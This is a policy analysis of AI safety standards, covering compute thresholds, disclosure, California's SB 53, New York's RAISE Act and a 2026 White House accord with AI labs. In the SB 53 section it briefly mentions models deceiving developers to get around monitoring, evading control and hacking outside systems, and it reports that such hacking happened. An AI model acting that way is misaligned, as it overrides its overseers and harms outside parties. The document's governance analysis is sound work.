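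GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, supports a broader global minimum standard. The standard would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control, much like the mandatory list in the EU's code of practice. Governments would require developers to test the most powerful models for these dangers before release and to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

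The article introduces these as "the four risks nobody disputes", but calls loss of control the most debated of them. Most of its evidence is that governments name the same dangers in laws and guidance. Governments can name the same dangers and still disagree about how likely they are, as companies do.

The proposal sets a threshold for training compute, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. Developers can count operations before anyone has tested the model, and governments already use similar thresholds. California's law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶ operations, and South Korea and China have reference points near that level. But the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the EU's threshold but not California's.

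Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After two years, a model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations could match an earlier one trained with 10²⁶, yet fall outside the rule. The GCSP article recommends reviewing the threshold as algorithms improve and combining it with evidence of what a model can do, which would require governments to agree on capability tests.

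### A short core with additions for sector and role

Saeri and colleagues propose dividing the list of risks into three tiers. They designed the scheme for disclosure, but a committee could divide safety requirements the same way.

| Tier | Who must report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | All large companies | Cyber threats that use AI |
| Sector | Companies in a vulnerable sector | Fraud, for finance companies |
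| Role | Companies whose role makes them responsible | Risks from many AI systems interacting, for deployers |

A large bank that deploys AI would report on all three examples. A committee would only have to agree on a short core that applies to everyone, and specialists could work out the rest. This division makes sense because a hospital and a retailer can face very different dangers from the same model.

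Climate reporting already has versions of both additions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol separates a company's direct emissions from the indirect emissions from what it buys and sells. An international reporting standard refers companies to guidance for their own industry. A hospital could similarly separate the risks it controls, such as the wrong person seeing a summary, from those that come with the model it bought.

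Someone still has to choose the core, decide which sectors are vulnerable and assign the roles. The Delphi panel's ratings are a reasonable starting point, but the panel rated the information sector extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, so a technology company's list would still be long. Roles also overlap. Of the 200 companies that Saeri and colleagues studied, 186 deploy AI and 86 build specialised systems, so at least 72 do both.

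The greatest weakness is that two lists can each leave out the same risk. Civil society groups feared this would happen to discrimination under the EU's code. A standard could reduce the problem by naming an organisation responsible for each risk and requiring the others to give that organisation the information it needs.

### Disclosure and the climate precedent

Disclosure standards require companies to answer questions publicly but do not set a required level of safety. If every company reports what it does about each risk on a shared list, the companies need to agree only on the list and its definitions. A company that thinks loss of control is very unlikely can say so and explain why.

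A fixed list also makes omissions easier to interpret. About a third of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk in the documents that Saeri and colleagues collected, and outsiders can't tell whether those companies had considered the risks and dismissed them. If there were a fixed list, the companies would have to respond to each item. Disclosure can also deteriorate without one. Gupta shows that Meta described the training data in the model card for its first LLaMA model but left this information out for Llama 2.

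The closest thing to an international standard is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run since February 2025. Reporting is voluntary, and nobody verifies the answers. In the first round, 24 organisations submitted reports, which reviewers found too general and inconsistent to compare easily.

Version 2.0, released in May 2026, replaced the open-ended questions with structured ones and has separate questions for model developers, application providers and deployers. Saeri and colleagues point out that it still has no questions about which AI risks an organisation faces or which risks each safeguard addresses. A company could therefore complete the form without naming any risks. Saeri and colleagues want companies to link each safeguard to the risks it addresses, and suggest companies could report against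 the existing lists of controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework.

Saeri and colleagues base their hopes for disclosure on climate reporting. At first, companies reported their emissions in inconsistent formats. Researchers compared the reports, an international task force recommended a common framework in 2017, and that framework later became part of mandatory standards. They also cite a study of the United Kingdom, which required listed companies to publish their emissions in annual reports. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

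This is encouraging evidence that compulsory reporting can change what companies do, but weaker evidence for the kind of AI disclosure that Saeri and colleagues propose. Britain introduced its requirement in 2013, before the task force existed, so the 8% doesn't measure the effect of the common framework. British companies also had to publish a number, in tonnes of carbon dioxide, which investors can compare between a bank and a steelworks and track over time. A sentence such as "we test our models for bias" gives investors much less to compare.

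Companies may also publish more instead of behaving better. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened in environmental and social reporting. An AI disclosure standard would probably work better if it included figures that outsiders could check, such as the number of serious failures in a year.

A company that worries disclosure would help attackers can state that its AI systems have security weaknesses without describing those weaknesses. American public companies already have to publicly describe how they manage cybersecurity risk.

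### Reporting incidents

Incident reports require less agreement about the future, because they describe things that have already happened. Someone who expects one serious attack a year and someone who expects one a century can agree to count attacks, though they still have to agree on what counts as an incident.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

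- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if it leads to death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

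The first three headings leave out near misses. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under the first heading. The list may also leave out cases where a model breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone. This has become a practical problem. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had hacked outside systems by September 2026.

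Leaving out near misses discards some of the best evidence for settling disagreements about how likely a rare disaster is. The GCSP article suggests a wider definition that includes any theft of model weights and any "behaviors outside intended limits". The second phrase is too broad, because it could cover every wrong answer from a chatbot.

Reporting deadlines differ too. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act allows about 72 hours. A developer covered by both laws can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline each time, so this disagreement causes relatively little trouble.

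California keeps the reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage honest reports, but other developers could miss details that would help them prevent the same failure. The White House's AI task force also told developers in October 2026 to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

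### How California and New York define a catastrophe

A public authority can also decide the matter itself. Lawmakers pass bills by majority vote, so an industry group can't block one simply by continuing to object. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, TechNet, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, and the bill still became law.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

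- Give expert-level help to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

The details exclude many harms. If a model carries out 20 separate thefts of $100 million each, the losses total $2 billion, but no single incident reaches the threshold. A cyberattack that a criminal closely supervises doesn't seem to fit the second category. Discrimination and job losses don't fit any category, however many people they affect.

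California's lawmakers decided which harms their law covers but let developers set their own capability thresholds. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, describe its thresholds and follow the framework. Two developers can therefore comply while using very different thresholds, much as they could under a process standard, but a large developer that violates its own framework is also breaking the law.

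New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 initially used a different definition, "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. An incident that killed 70 people, injured nobody else and caused less than $1 billion in damages would have counted as a catastrophe in California but not as critical harm in New York.

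That difference didn't last. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" when she signed it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement. The text from the New York State Senate repeals the earlier article and copies some of California's legislative findings almost word for word. The new law closely follows California's in many respects, with a few important differences, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

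New York and California moved closer together without anyone having to prove how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Governor Hochul wanted clearer duties, and California already had a text that New York could copy. Letting an authority decide has this advantage, but the result can be arbitrary, and any omissions in a definition carry over to the states that copy it.

New York may be able to correct some mistakes without passing another law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules. The regulator would need enough expertise to use that power well, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby it.

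### The White House accord and its missing standards

The federal government has decided much less. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the process.

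The monitoring should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that models do not access technical systems in unintended ways. The companies agreed on these subjects without ranking them, and the word "like" leaves the list open.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies met the task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then promised:

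| Promise | Due |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that checks how safe the models are | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work.

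The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* promises "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which is much weaker than promising a common minimum. Six companies could write six different standards, and each company's auditor could confirm that the company had met its own.

By 6 December 2026, the White House had published the accord and the dates but not the standards, which the companies had eight more weeks to finish. The companies may never publish the standards, since they promised only to have them in place. If they do, it will be most useful to check whether all six use the same test for unauthorised access to outside systems, a risk they have all promised to control.

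Basu describes the accord as formalised self-regulation, which seems right. The government chose the general subjects and negotiated the deadlines, and the companies will decide what level of safety to require. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The accord mentions future laws or regulations, so the government could still turn some of these promises into legal requirements.

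### Why different priorities can be useful

A standard that made every company adopt the same priorities could do harm if those priorities were wrong. If experts are 60% confident that biological weapons are the most serious risk, and a standard directs nearly all safety spending towards them, there is a 40% chance that the industry is neglecting something worse. If companies follow their own judgement instead, at least one of them may already be working on the most serious risk, and the others can use what it learns.

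Spreading the work across risks has a drawback, because some safeguards need a lot of money before they work at all. Five companies that each spend $10 million on a different risk may achieve less than if they spent the combined $50 million on one. Spreading the work makes the most sense when nobody knows which risk is worst and research is fairly cheap.

Recent history gives some reason to doubt early rankings of AI risks. Manheim and colleagues argue that a safety standard written for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023, because OpenAI had changed the underlying model and added images. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, which used a language model to pursue plans with many steps. Most people had assumed that a text-only model couldn't do this, so auditors hadn't tested for it. A committee that had already prioritized offensive or false text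 might have left companies with little money for studying agents.

Manheim and colleagues consider the spread of inconsistent standards harmful in itself. They want a permanent board, like accounting's, that keeps updating the methods auditors use. Such a board could correct mistaken priorities much faster than a committee that revises its standard every five years, but its members would still have to choose priorities. Manheim and colleagues also warn that industry has captured standards and regulators in other fields.

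### Harms that need a common floor

The argument for variety is strong for research, because one company's discovery can protect everyone, but weak when one company's carelessness can undo the others' safeguards.

Suppose ten developers have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and 100 people a year try to get that help. If all ten have safeguards that stop 90% of these people, ten people still get help. If only nine have the safeguards, all 100 people can use the tenth developer's model. Some would give up or fail to find it, but the nine careful developers would still prevent far less harm than one would expect from their own test results.

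Biased hiring is different because if nine companies make their recruitment tools fair and a tenth doesn't, the applicants assessed by the nine tools still benefit. There may be a good case for a legal minimum here too, since the tenth company's applicants also deserve protection.

Loss of control resembles the weapons example. A developer that delays a dangerous model reduces the risk from its own systems, but it can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one, and it may lose customers by waiting. Anthropic gave a related reason for dropping its promise to act regardless of what competitors did. For such harms, a minimum standard needs to cover every developer capable of causing them, including those that consider the risk small.

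Without ranking every risk, lawmakers could set minimum standards for a few harms that one developer can cause for everyone, and let companies set their other priorities. Lawmakers would still have to choose those harms and decide how strict to be, possibly before the evidence is good.

A minimum standard therefore needs a way to change. SB 53 has a limited one. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers the law covers. The review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so lawmakers will have to notice for themselves if a new kind of disaster becomes plausible.
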